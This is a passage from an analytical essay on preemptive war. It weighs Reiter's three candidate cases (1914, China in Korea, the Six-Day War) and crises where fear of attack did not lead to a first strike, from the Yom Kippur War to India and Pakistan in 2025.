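| Chance that such a crisis ended in preemptive war | 1% | 50% |

Both columns are consistent with Reiter's count of three preemptive wars. In one, leaders were tempted to strike first 300 times and did so three times. In the other, they were tempted only six times and still struck first three times. If a new weapon produced 20 more such crises and leaders behaved as before, we would expect 0.2 additional preemptive wars in the first case, where leaders were restrained, and 10 in the second, where crises were rare.

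Lindley's databases give a rough minimum for the chance that a crisis leads to preemptive war. They record about 2,300 disputes since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Three preemptive wars in 2,300 disputes is about one in 770. But most of these disputes probably involved no serious fear of a first strike, so the chance in the dangerous ones must have been higher. To find out how much higher, a researcher would have to identify the crises in which leaders feared an attack and see what those leaders did.

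The preemptive share of wars can also change when the number of preemptive wars does not. Lindley found that preemptive and preventive wars together made up 15% to 18% of wars before 1900 and 30% to 39% after 1945. Suppose 5 of the 30 wars in one period were preemptive or preventive, or 17%. If the next period had the same 5 but only 10 wars of other kinds instead of 25, the share would be 33%. Lindley's figures could therefore mean that fear was causing more wars or that states were starting fewer wars of other kinds.

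### Whether an advantage in attack brings more war

Another approach is to test whether war was more frequent in periods when attacking was more advantageous. Fearon (1997) attempted this for Europe in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*. He defined the offence-defence balance as the difference between what a state could expect from attacking and what it could expect from defending against an attack, which is essentially the comparison that defines a first-strike advantage.

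Fearon judged whether offence or defence was stronger by how wars were fought rather than by sorting weapons into offensive and defensive types, since many weapons can serve both purposes. He inferred that defence was stronger when evenly matched armies fought for years and wore each other down, and that offence was stronger when their wars were short and ended in decisive battles.

By this measure, defence was stronger from 1648 to 1789, when wars tended to last several years, with many contests of attrition and few decisive battles. Offence was stronger from 1815 to 1914, after the French Revolution and Napoleon had introduced mass armies. Fearon found that wars were less frequent and on average less bloody in the later period, the opposite of what we would expect if an advantage in attack causes war.

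Fearon suggests that rulers became more cautious because they had more to lose. Before the French Revolution, a king could fight for a border province without much danger to his throne. After Napoleon, a defeated ruler was more likely to lose his capital and his power. States may also have responded to this danger with diplomacy, and Fearon mentions the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed their disputes after 1815. An advantage in attack might then coincide with peace because governments recognised the advantage and took precautions.

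Fearon calls the overall evidence "decidedly mixed". Since 1648, states that share a border have been much more likely to fight each other than states that do not, as one would expect if distance helps the defender, though neighbours also have more to quarrel about. The major powers have also avoided war with one another in the nuclear age, which Fearon counts as evidence that strong defence promotes peace, because secure second-strike forces favour the defender.

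The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had reached a different conclusion. He made a rough survey of European wars after 1815 and found that they occurred largely when attackers had the advantage. Fearon objects that Van Evera counted diplomacy as part of the balance between offence and defence, so an attacker's advantage grew whenever other powers failed to unite against it. Fearon thinks this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it.

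Fearon's own test is only indirect evidence about preemption. Armies may win quickly because they are good at attacking, even if it makes little difference which side moves first. He also counted wars of every kind, and his two periods differed in many ways besides military technology. Still, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that a growing advantage in attack will automatically lead to more war, at least when the attacker's ruler could lose everything.

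### The First World War and the problem of severity

The century of relative peace that Fearon describes ended in 1914 with the First World War, which is also on Reiter's list. That war killed about nine million soldiers, but in a count of wars it has the same weight as one that barely passed the threshold of 1,000 battle casualties.

The disagreement over what drove Germany in 1914 affects whether World War I belongs on Reiter's list. Removing it would lower the preemptive share of wars from 4.5% to 3%, a small change given the uncertainty, but would also exclude most of the deaths in his three preemptive wars.

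Cold War strategists worried more about how much harm a war would do than about how often one would happen. If a crisis has a 1% chance of ending in a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people, the expected loss is one million lives. None of Reiter's 67 wars included a nuclear exchange, so they can't be used to estimate directly how likely a nuclear war is or how many people it would kill.

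## The three candidate cases: 1914, Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War

Reiter classed the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War as preemptive, but historians still disagree about why each began. It helps to ask of each war whether the attacker expected its enemy to attack within days or weeks, whether it attacked because it would gain by striking first, and whether war would probably have come anyway.

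The answer to the last question shows whether fear caused a war or only made it start sooner, but it doesn't determine whether the war was preemptive.

### The July Crisis of 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary's leaders blamed Serbia and wanted to crush it, but Russia was likely to defend Serbia. On 5 and 6 July, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later.

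Austria-Hungary did not fear that Serbia was about to invade, so its initial attack on Serbia was not preemptive. The argument that the First World War was preemptive concerns the following week, when the Balkan war spread to the great powers.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 July | Russia begins military preparations short of mobilisation |
| 29 July | Tsar Nicholas II approves general mobilisation, then replaces it with a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary |
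| 30 July | The tsar agrees to general mobilisation, starting the next day |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilisation; Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop its own |
| 1 August | France and Germany mobilise; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

To mobilise, a country called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by rail. Russia needed much longer to do this than Germany, and the German war plan depended on the difference. The plan, named after the former army chief Alfred von Schlieffen, was to send most of the army through Belgium to defeat France in about six weeks while a small force held off the Russians in the east.

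Every day that Germany waited while Russia mobilised left it less time to beat France. Germany's war plan also required its troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising. German mobilisation therefore led almost directly to an invasion, whereas other armies could mobilise and wait behind their own borders.

### Whether the timetables forced war

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the outbreak of war in 1914 "war by timetable". The political scientist Richard Betts takes a similar view in his Carnegie Council essay. He argues that the great powers all relied on rapid mobilisation and offensive plans, so once one began to mobilise, the others had to follow. A government that waited risked being struck first or leaving its allies to fight alone. Betts regards 1914 as the starkest warning of where preemption can lead.

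Germany had no ready plan for fighting Russia without attacking France, which left its leaders little room to change course. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg nevertheless doubts that military schedules overwhelmed diplomacy. In his essay for the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he finds that there was little diplomacy to overwhelm, because the continental powers gave hardly any thought to the terms of a settlement. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, did try to arrange one, but only at the last minute.

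Trachtenberg also argues that the danger of war itself pushed governments to compromise. Germany's refusal to make concessions until the very end could therefore have been hard bargaining rather than a decision to go to war. But he accepts that mobilisation mattered. He thinks many historians have underrated how far Germany was reacting to Russia, and that Russian and French leaders hid their preparations because they knew how dangerous these preparations were.

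Even so, German leaders probably did not expect to be attacked within days. On 31 July the tsar promised the Kaiser that Russian troops would take no provocative action while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. France had ordered its troops to stay about ten kilometres back from the German border. The German government could doubt these gestures, and it had reason to expect a Russian offensive within weeks if war broke out. But its most urgent worry was that its own plan would fail if it lost its head start. That motive is close to preemption because days mattered, but it rested on the assumption that war was coming anyway.

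### Whether Germany wanted war before Russia grew stronger

In the 1960s, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had deliberately brought about the war. In his account, the Kaiser and his military chiefs decided on war at a "War Council" in December 1912 but put off the date. They believed Germany had to fight before a rearming Russia reached full strength in about 1917, and they used the assassination as the occasion.

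Historians have given up parts of this account. According to Trachtenberg, almost none now believe that the War Council decided on war, and Fischer said in 1988 that he had never claimed it did. Most have also abandoned the idea that Germany's rulers wanted a war to save themselves from socialism at home. In June 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones.

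The case for a preventive motive has held up much better, and Trachtenberg accepts it despite his criticisms of Fischer. In the months before the war, Moltke told Germany's foreign minister that the army could still more or less match its enemies but that in two or three years he would not know how to cope with them. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks German leaders finally chose war because they were convinced they could not win the arms race. Annika Mombauer, who has studied Moltke's career, argues that he had long pressed for an early war. At the 1912 meeting he said that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Levy also regards preventive reasoning as central to Germany's decisions in 1914.

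Germany may have been willing to risk war without wanting it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute this view to the historian Konrad Jarausch, who describes German policy as a "calculated risk". In this account, Germany hoped to make gains for itself and Austria-Hungary and knew that the attempt might lead to a continental war.

The order of events suggests that Germany had a motive other than preemption. It promised to support Austria-Hungary more than three weeks before Russia's general mobilisation. A government that worried only about being struck first would have had little reason to encourage a crisis that could draw Russia into a war. German leaders were pleased when Russia mobilised before them, because they could then present the war to their own people as defensive. Their decision to wait for Russia's mobilisation therefore does not show that they attacked because of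 it.

Beliefs in 1914 about how the war would go are harder to interpret. Van Evera (1984) describes a widespread belief before the war that attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had greatly strengthened the defence. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm". People who believed this would have seen a large advantage in striking first.

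Moltke, however, does not seem to have been one of them. Trachtenberg draws on the historian Stig Förster, who found that Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting. The General Staff concluded from its studies that the army could not surround and destroy the French forces as Schlieffen had intended. In May 1914 Moltke's Austrian counterpart asked him what he would do if the campaign in the west failed and Russia attacked in the east. Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could. He favoured war in 1914 mainly because he thought Germany's chances would be even worse later, not because he was confident a first strike would bring victory.

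Trachtenberg finds preventive thinking in Russia and France as well as in Germany. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that Russia and France would have preferred peace and that they mobilised because they expected war within days, whereas Germany preferred a continental war even to a limited war against Serbia. The historian Stephen Schuker, also replying to Trachtenberg, adds that preventive thinking in Russia and France was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there.

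If Copeland is right, Russia and France were the governments that most feared an imminent attack, and they responded by preparing to fight, while Germany invaded its neighbours for a different reason. The First World War would then be a poor example of a preemptive war, although fear of imminent attack played a large part in how it began.

Scholars disagree about whether Germany's fear of Russia was reasonable, but its motive was preventive either way. Schuker argues that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would become hostile once it had rearmed, while Jervis thinks their fears do not look unreasonable.

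The historian John Röhl argues in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge Blog, 2014) that the great powers came much closer to a general war in late 1912 than most accounts allow. Germany had already decided to support Austria-Hungary if it fought Russia over Serbia, and only the threat of British intervention held Germany back. This weakens the claim that the war of 1914 was an improbable accident. But it also shows that Germany could still be deterred, so it is hard to call the war inevitable.

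By 1 August 1914, a wider war was likely even if Germany had delayed its attack, because Austria-Hungary was already fighting Serbia and Russia had mobilised. If diplomats had ended the crisis in mid-July, a later war would have been much less certain. German generals might have found another occasion for war before 1917, or the opportunity they were waiting for might have passed.

### China's entry into the Korean War

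North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The United States sent troops to defend the South under the United Nations (UN) flag. It also sent warships into the strait between China and Taiwan, where Mao Zedong's defeated rivals in the Chinese civil war had taken refuge. Mao's government began gathering an army near the Korean border in July.

In September, UN forces landed at Inchon, far behind the front, and routed the North Korean army. South Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel, the prewar border, at the start of October. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed as well. Many officials in Washington thought the warning was a bluff, partly because they did not trust the ambassador.

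American troops crossed within a week and advanced towards the Yalu, the river that forms most of Korea's border with China. Chinese soldiers began to cross the river secretly on 19 October. They attacked on 25 October, then broke off contact in early November. On 24 November the UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, opened what he expected to be the final offensive of the war. The next day the Chinese began a far larger attack, and by the end of the year they had driven the UN army out of North Korea.

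### What Beijing feared

The case for calling China's intervention preemptive is that Chinese leaders expected the Americans to continue into China once they reached the Yalu. The UN army was only weeks from the river, so an attack might have seemed imminent.

But in the messages and speeches that have become public, Chinese leaders describe a more lasting danger. On 13 October, Mao wrote to Zhou that if the enemy reached the Yalu, China's entire north-eastern border army would be tied down and the enemy would control the electricity supply of southern Manchuria, a major industrial region. Later that month, Zhou told Chinese officials that China would have to guard the river year after year without knowing when the enemy might come.

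Mao's instructions for the campaign also fit this reading. On 14 October he wrote that if UN forces stopped near Pyongyang and Wonsan, well short of the Yalu, Chinese troops would not attack them for six months and would use the time to train and obtain better weapons. Leaders who expected an invasion regardless would have been less willing to give the enemy those six months. Mao seems to have thought that time might favour China if the UN army halted, but not if it reached the border.

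Historians disagree about how much of Mao's motive was defensive. Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) presented the intervention as a reluctant response to a threat to China's security. Thomas Christensen, who studied Mao's telegrams, emphasised Mao's fear of a permanent American presence in North Korea. Chen Jian, in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), used newer Chinese sources to argue that Mao also wanted to strengthen the revolution at home and raise China's standing in Asia. Chen thinks Mao was leaning towards war before any American troops crossed the 38th parallel. The more these wider ambitions drove the intervention, the weaker the case for calling it preemptive.

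Surprise helped the Chinese army, which marched at night and hid during the day, and MacArthur badly underestimated its size. But Zhou's warning risked giving up that surprise, which suggests that China would have preferred to stop the American advance without a fight. After the warning failed, China wanted to fight while North Korea still held some territory and before the UN army had settled along the Yalu. This was mainly a preference for fighting sooner rather than later, even though the opportunity would last only weeks.

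Betts considers it almost certain that American forces would not have attacked China after reaching the river. Later events partly support him. President Harry Truman refused to extend the war to China even after the Chinese army had inflicted a major defeat on American forces, and he dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general publicly challenged this policy. This evidence isn't conclusive, because by then the Americans had learned that fighting China meant heavy losses. Still, if China had stayed out of Korea, the two countries would probably not have gone to war in 1950.

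That does not rule out preemption, since Chinese leaders could have been sincerely wrong about American intentions. The stronger objection is that, in their own statements, they described a danger without saying when it would come. China also joined a war already under way rather than starting one.

### How the Six-Day War began

Early in 1967, Israel and Syria were in conflict over land along their border, the headwaters of the Jordan River, and Palestinian guerrilla raids from Syria. On 7 April, Israeli aircraft shot down six Syrian fighters. On 13 May, the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that 10 to 12 Israeli brigades had gathered to invade Syria.

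Egypt had promised to defend Syria, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula, next to Israel. According to RAND, he also sent his chief of staff to Damascus. The chief of staff reported on 15 May that he could find no sign of an Israeli build-up, but by then the Egyptian troops were already moving. Nasser had reason to think a show of force might be enough to deter Israel. In 1960 he had sent troops into Sinai during an earlier quarrel between Israel and Syria, and many Egyptians believed this had prevented an Israeli attack.

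Nasser now went further than he had in 1960. He demanded the removal of the UN peacekeepers who had separated the two armies since 1957. On 22 May he announced that he would close the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, to Israeli ships. Most of Israel's oil came through the strait, and Israel had warned for years that it would treat a closure as a cause for war. Nasser put the chance of war at more than 50%. On 30 May, Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

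By 19 May, Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff, was considering an attack on the Egyptian air force. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol held the army back for more than two weeks while he sought help from the United States. American officials had warned Israel not to attack, and Israeli leaders remembered how angrily Washington had reacted to their invasion of Sinai in 1956.

The United States offered to organise an international fleet to break the blockade, but few countries wanted to join. Israeli generals also complained that the fleet would do nothing about the Egyptian army in Sinai or Israel's weakened deterrence. By early June, American opposition to an attack had softened. On 1 June Eshkol brought Moshe Dayan, who favoured immediate action, into the government as defence minister. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and the next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force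 on the ground.

### The case that Israel preempted an attack

RAND accepts that many Israeli leaders believed an Arab attack was imminent. Two Egyptian reconnaissance flights had photographed the nuclear reactor at Dimona, where Israel was secretly developing nuclear weapons, and some officials thought Egypt was about to bomb it. In 1966, Nasser had threatened war if Israel built an atomic bomb. Betts says the evidence of Arab preparations was "as good as such evidence ever gets" and considers 1967 the only clear case in which preemption was right.

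Israel's leaders also saw a very large advantage in striking first. Eshkol believed the first five minutes would be decisive and that what mattered was which side attacked the other's airfields first. Israel was so small that an Arab offensive could cut it in two. Its cabinet never seriously considered letting the Arab states strike first, even though that would have won Israel more sympathy abroad.

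Egypt did have a plan to attack. Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, the head of its armed forces, had prepared Operation Dawn, which was to begin on about 27 May. Egyptian aircraft would bomb Israel's airfields, ports and cities, as well as Dimona, and ground forces would then cut across the Negev desert in southern Israel.

Nasser did not let the attack go ahead. The historian Michael Oren says Nasser called it off after the Soviet Union told him the Americans knew about it. Other historians say he had already decided against striking first, because an Egyptian attack might lose him Soviet support and bring the United States into the war on Israel's side. They doubt that Egypt would ever have carried out Amer's plan.

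Operation Dawn shows that Israel's fears had some basis, but it does little to explain the attack of 5 June. On 25 May, Israel sent Washington urgent messages that an Egyptian attack was imminent. American intelligence investigated and rejected the claim. Eshkol seems to have doubted it too, since he wrote on a copy of one of the messages that it was all meant "to create an alibi". Israel did not attack around the date when Egypt may have come closest to attacking, but went to war nine days later.

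### The case that Israel did not expect an attack

American and Israeli intelligence judged that the Egyptian troops in Sinai were in defensive positions, though they might have moved against Israel if it invaded Syria. RAND quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who writes that scholars generally agree that Nasser neither wanted nor planned a war and had taken brinkmanship too far.

Several members of the Israeli government later said much the same. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. "We decided to attack him," he said. Abba Eban, the foreign minister in 1967, wrote that Nasser wanted "victory without war". Another minister, Mordechai Bentov, said that politicians had afterwards exaggerated the danger of extermination to justify keeping the land Israel had captured.

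These statements deserve some caution. Begin was defending his own invasion of Lebanon and wanted to show that Israel had chosen to fight before, although he described the 1967 war as a response to aggression. Bentov was arguing against the annexation of Arab land. A few ministers also cannot speak for the whole cabinet, whose members may have voted for war for different reasons.

Israel's three-week delay is more revealing, because leaders who were sure that Egypt would attack any day, and that the first five minutes would decide the war, would have taken an enormous risk by waiting. The delay suggests either that many of them doubted an attack was close or that they feared losing American support even more. The same fear would influence Israel's decision in 1973. The biggest changes in early June were in the American position and the make-up of the Israeli cabinet. The Arab threat had also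 grown when Jordan joined the alliance, but this did not mean that Egypt had set a new date for an attack.

Israel also had reasons to attack that did not depend on an Egyptian first strike. It wanted to reopen the strait and restore its power to deter its neighbours. It also had to end an expensive mobilisation. Most of its soldiers were reservists called away from farms, factories and offices. RAND reports that the long wait disrupted the economy and hurt the soldiers' morale. Betts thinks Israel would have risked economic collapse if it had kept the army mobilised for long.

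A change to Schelling's game shows how this burden could lead to war. In the payoffs used earlier, peace was worth 10 to each side, and a country did better by striking only if the chance of an enemy strike was above 50%. Suppose that a stand-off is worth only 8 to the mobilised country and the other payoffs stay the same. That country now does better by striking if the chance of an enemy strike is above 25%. If the stand-off is worth less than 7, it does better by striking even when it is certain that the enemy will not. Waiting was a greater burden for Israel than for Egypt, which had a larger standing army, so Israeli leaders might have chosen war even if they thought an attack unlikely.

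The advantage of surprise is therefore a better explanation of how Israel fought than of why it went to war. Once the cabinet concluded that it would have to fight over the strait and the troops in Sinai, it had strong reason to begin by attacking Egypt's airfields. Dayan's aims also went well beyond stopping an attack. On 2 June he replaced a plan for a limited operation with one to destroy the Egyptian army.

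War was probably coming even without the strike of 5 June. Nasser could hardly reopen the strait without humiliation, Israel was unwilling to accept its closure, and no other country seemed ready to open it by force. But Israel would most likely have started that later war too. Nasser assumed in his planning that Israel would strike first.

### Verdicts

The Six-Day War is the strongest candidate for a preemptive war, because at least some of the leaders who chose it expected an attack soon and saw a decisive advantage in striking first. Korea is the weakest candidate. None of the three clearly meets Reiter's requirement that fear of an imminent attack be the main cause.

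| War and attacker | Did it expect an attack within days or weeks? | Did it attack because of the gain from striking first? | Would war probably have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, Germany | Partly: it expected war with Russia but mainly feared losing its head start | Partly: its plan required speed, but the wish to fight before Russia grew stronger probably mattered more | Yes by 1 August; uncertain if diplomats had ended the crisis in July |
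| Korean War, China | Probably not: it mainly feared a lasting hostile presence on its border | Probably not: surprise helped, but it mainly wanted to fight before UN forces settled on the Yalu | Probably not, if China had stayed out |
| Six-Day War, Israel | Some leaders did and others did not | Partly: the gain explains the surprise air strike better than the decision for war | Probably, but not because Egypt would have attacked |

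## Crises in which fear of attack did not lead to a first strike

In October 1973 Israel learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack and let them strike first, even though its evidence was much better than in 1967. Such crises help show whether preemptive wars are rare because leaders seldom expect an attack or because they hold back when they do.

### Israel's warning in October 1973

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights since the Six-Day War. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, offered peace in return for the land and turned to war after Israel refused. Israeli intelligence called war improbable until the night before it began. According to RAND, the analysts thought Egypt's preparations were a regular exercise and Syria's were a sign that it feared an Israeli attack.

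Prime Minister Golda Meir took seriously the possibility that the Arab states feared an Israeli attack. On 5 October she asked Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, to assure them and the Soviet Union that Israel did not mean to attack (Burr 2003, *The October War and U.S. Policy*). Such an assurance might keep the peace between two countries that are only afraid of each other, but it could not help here because Egypt and Syria wanted their land back.

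At 3:50 the next morning, Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Zamir had met Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian source, in London. Marwan said that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening and described the Egyptian plan in detail. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan put the chance of an attack at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind.

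### The debate over an air strike

Meir met her advisers at 8:05. The chief of staff, General David Elazar, wanted to bomb Syria before it could attack. He had argued in December 1972 that Israel should act against Syria first if a joint attack was coming, according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. He now said a strike would give Israel "a huge advantage and save many lives", as Ynetnews reports in *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. Israeli aircraft could destroy the Syrian air force at noon and would need another 30 hours to destroy Syria's anti-aircraft missiles.

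Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, had favoured immediate action in 1967, but in 1973 he ruled out striking first, even five minutes before the enemy attacked. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still doubted that war would come at all, because he thought Sadat knew Egypt would lose.

The advisers also disagreed about calling up reservists, who were three-quarters of the army and needed at least 24 hours to get ready, according to The Jerusalem Post. Dayan proposed calling up only 50,000 to 60,000 because he feared that a full call-up would make Israel look like the aggressor. Elazar wanted 200,000. He expected the world to blame Israel whatever it did, and preferred to take the blame and win. Meir approved a large call-up but not the strike.

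Meir decided against striking first mainly to keep American support. "If we strike first, we won't get help from anybody," she said, in RAND's account. Kissinger had earlier advised two Israeli ambassadors that their country must never be the one to start a war. At 10:15 Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, although she told him that a first strike would make Israel's position much easier. Later that day Kissinger warned Israel against a strike, but Meir had already decided, so his earlier advice probably mattered more.

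Meir also thought that nobody would believe Israel if it claimed self-defence. She was probably right about Washington. That same morning, *Memorandum From William B. Quandt of the National Security Council Staff* told the White House that American intelligence still saw no sign of an imminent attack. The agencies preferred to attribute the unusual activity to a quarrel between the Arab states and the Soviet Union. If Israel had bombed Syria at noon, it could not have proved that Syria had been about to attack.

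The Israeli cabinet was still discussing the coming war when the sirens sounded at about 2 p.m. Israeli leaders had expected the attack at 6 p.m. Marwan had said only that it would come before dark, but officials turned this into 6 p.m. as they passed his message along.

### What a strike would have gained

Elazar's plan would have given Israel two hours of bombing before the Arab armies moved, and this might have destroyed the Syrian air force. Israel turned out not to need it. Doyle writes in *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the USAF* that Israeli pilots won nearly all their air battles and that not one bomb fell on Israel during the war.

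The Arab anti-aircraft missiles were a much greater danger, because they kept Israeli aircraft from supporting the troops on the ground. Elazar himself estimated that destroying the Syrian missiles would have taken until the evening of 7 October. Israel did attack them that day, but destroyed only one battery and lost six Phantom jets. The pilots did not know where the mobile launchers had moved, and commanders kept diverting aircraft to help the army. A strike before the war would have avoided the diversions, but the missiles might still have been hard to find.

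After the war, Elazar maintained that a first strike would have changed its course and might have saved many lives, according to JTA's *Elazar Says Mrs. Meir Overruled His Recommendation for a Pre-emptive Strike*. He had reason to defend his reputation, since an official inquiry had criticised him and forced him to resign. But Meir also regretted her decision not to strike first by the second day of fighting, according to Ynetnews' *2nd day*. About 2,200 Israeli soldiers died in the war. RAND thinks a first strike would probably have shortened the war and reduced Israel's losses, but is unsure whether it would have stopped Egypt and Syria from achieving their aims.

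RAND nevertheless concludes that Meir chose sensibly. American aircraft brought Israel more than 22,000 tons of weapons and equipment during the war, and Israel needed American support in the negotiations afterwards. The United States might have helped even if Israel had struck first. The Soviet Union was supplying Egypt and Syria, and on the day the war began Kissinger told a Chinese diplomat that he wanted to show that countries with Soviet help could not achieve their aims. But Meir could not count on American help after a first strike.

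### Why Israel held back in 1973 but not in 1967

Israel depended more on the United States in 1973 than in 1967. France had stopped supplying it with weapons after the Six-Day War, which left the United States as its only major source. Israel was also less vulnerable to a first strike. In 1967 an Arab offensive could have cut the country in two, but in 1973 the Egyptian army had to cross the Suez Canal and then the Sinai desert to reach Israel.

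The payoffs from Schelling's game help show how these two changes worked together. With the payoffs in the original table and a 99% chance of an enemy strike, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking is worth 3.04. Waiting would be the better choice only if the diplomatic penalty for striking first exceeded 2.94.

Suppose instead that the country would end up with 2 rather than 0 if the enemy attacked first. Waiting is then worth 2.08, and a diplomatic penalty of just under 1 is enough to prevent a strike. Israel's new territory therefore made it easier for American disapproval to restrain it.

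Meir held back in 1973 because Israel could have lost weapons and diplomatic support from a particular ally if it looked like the aggressor, not because international law forbade a strike. Betts knows of no case in which a government thought it needed to go to war but refrained because of international law. A country without such an ally, or with one that wanted it to attack, might have chosen differently.

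### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Analysts thought the sites might hold 16 to 24 missiles, according to a transcript from the JFK Library. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missiles before they were ready to fire. That attack would have been mainly preventive, since the Americans did not expect the Soviet Union to use the missiles within days. But it might have set off a preemptive exchange by making each side fear that the other was about to launch.

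*Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026) reproduces the record of a White House discussion on 20 October. The advisers who favoured bombing argued for acting at once, partly because the Soviets would soon camouflage the missiles and the United States might then never find them. Kennedy agreed that the threat grew worse each day.

But the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and one surviving missile could have destroyed an American city. On 21 October, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor put the probability of destroying them at 90%, according to the CIA's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President, Attorney General, Secretary McNamara, General Taylor*. If they meant the chance of destroying all 24 missiles, there was a 10% chance that at least one would survive. If they meant the chance for each missile, and the chances were independent,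 there was about a 92% chance that at least one would survive.

The attack would also have been large, since Kennedy's advisers agreed that military action had to include an invasion and occupation of Cuba. They did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons and might have used them against the invaders. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which stopped further deliveries and left him free to bomb later. His government also worried about how allies would react, but the fear of nuclear retaliation, in Cuba or elsewhere, seems to have mattered more.

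Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, came closer to proposing preemption. On 26 October he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He urged Khrushchev to use Soviet nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded, before the United States could use its own. Khrushchev refused and later told Castro that this would have started a world war. A Soviet first strike would have gained little, because the United States had far more long-range nuclear weapons and could have destroyed the Soviet Union with those that survived.

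Betts lists the Cuban missile crisis among those that could have ended like 1914 or worse, partly because American nuclear forces were on hair-trigger alert. The leaders' caution would not have helped if a local commander had acted on his own. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet officer in Cuba ordered his men to shoot down an American spy plane without approval from Moscow, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate.

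### False alarms between 1979 and 1983

Early-warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack in the following decades. On 9 November 1979, American computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced two more alarms, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted these alarms because the number of missiles displayed kept changing and the warning sensors detected nothing.

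On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he later said he had not been sure. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

If the alarms had been real, launching at once would have used missiles that the enemy was about to destroy in their silos. But both countries also had missiles on submarines, so an officer could wait for better evidence without leaving his country unable to retaliate if the attack turned out to be real.

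Officers dismissed all of these alarms before any president or Soviet leader had to decide how to respond. The alarms are evidence that people distrust a single warning, especially when other instruments contradict it. They are much weaker evidence that a leader who was convinced an attack was coming would show restraint.

The NATO exercise Able Archer might have been a better test of whether fear of attack leads to a first strike. In November 1983 the alliance rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously expected an attack. If they did, they waited for more evidence rather than strike first.

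### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and both have had nuclear weapons since at least the 1990s. In the winter of 1986–87, Pakistan's leaders feared that a huge Indian military exercise near the border was cover for an invasion. They moved armoured units into positions that threatened Indian territory, and India then feared a Pakistani attack. The two governments talked and agreed to withdraw their troops. Both sides had prepared to fight and were unsure of each other's plans, but neither wanted a war.

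A similar fear arose in February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India bombed what it called a militant camp in Pakistan, and Pakistan replied with air strikes. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, wrote in his memoir *Never Give an Inch* (2023) that an Indian official told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for use. Pakistan's army chief denied this and said he believed India was preparing its own. By Pompeo's account, American diplomats spent the night persuading each government that the other was not preparing a nuclear attack.

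In the clearest case, in 2025, Pakistan expected an Indian attack and did not strike first. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 30 April, Pakistan's information minister said his government had credible intelligence that India would attack within 24 to 36 hours. Pakistan put its forces on alert. India attacked on 7 May with air strikes on what it described as militant bases. The two countries fought until 10 May, when they agreed to stop.

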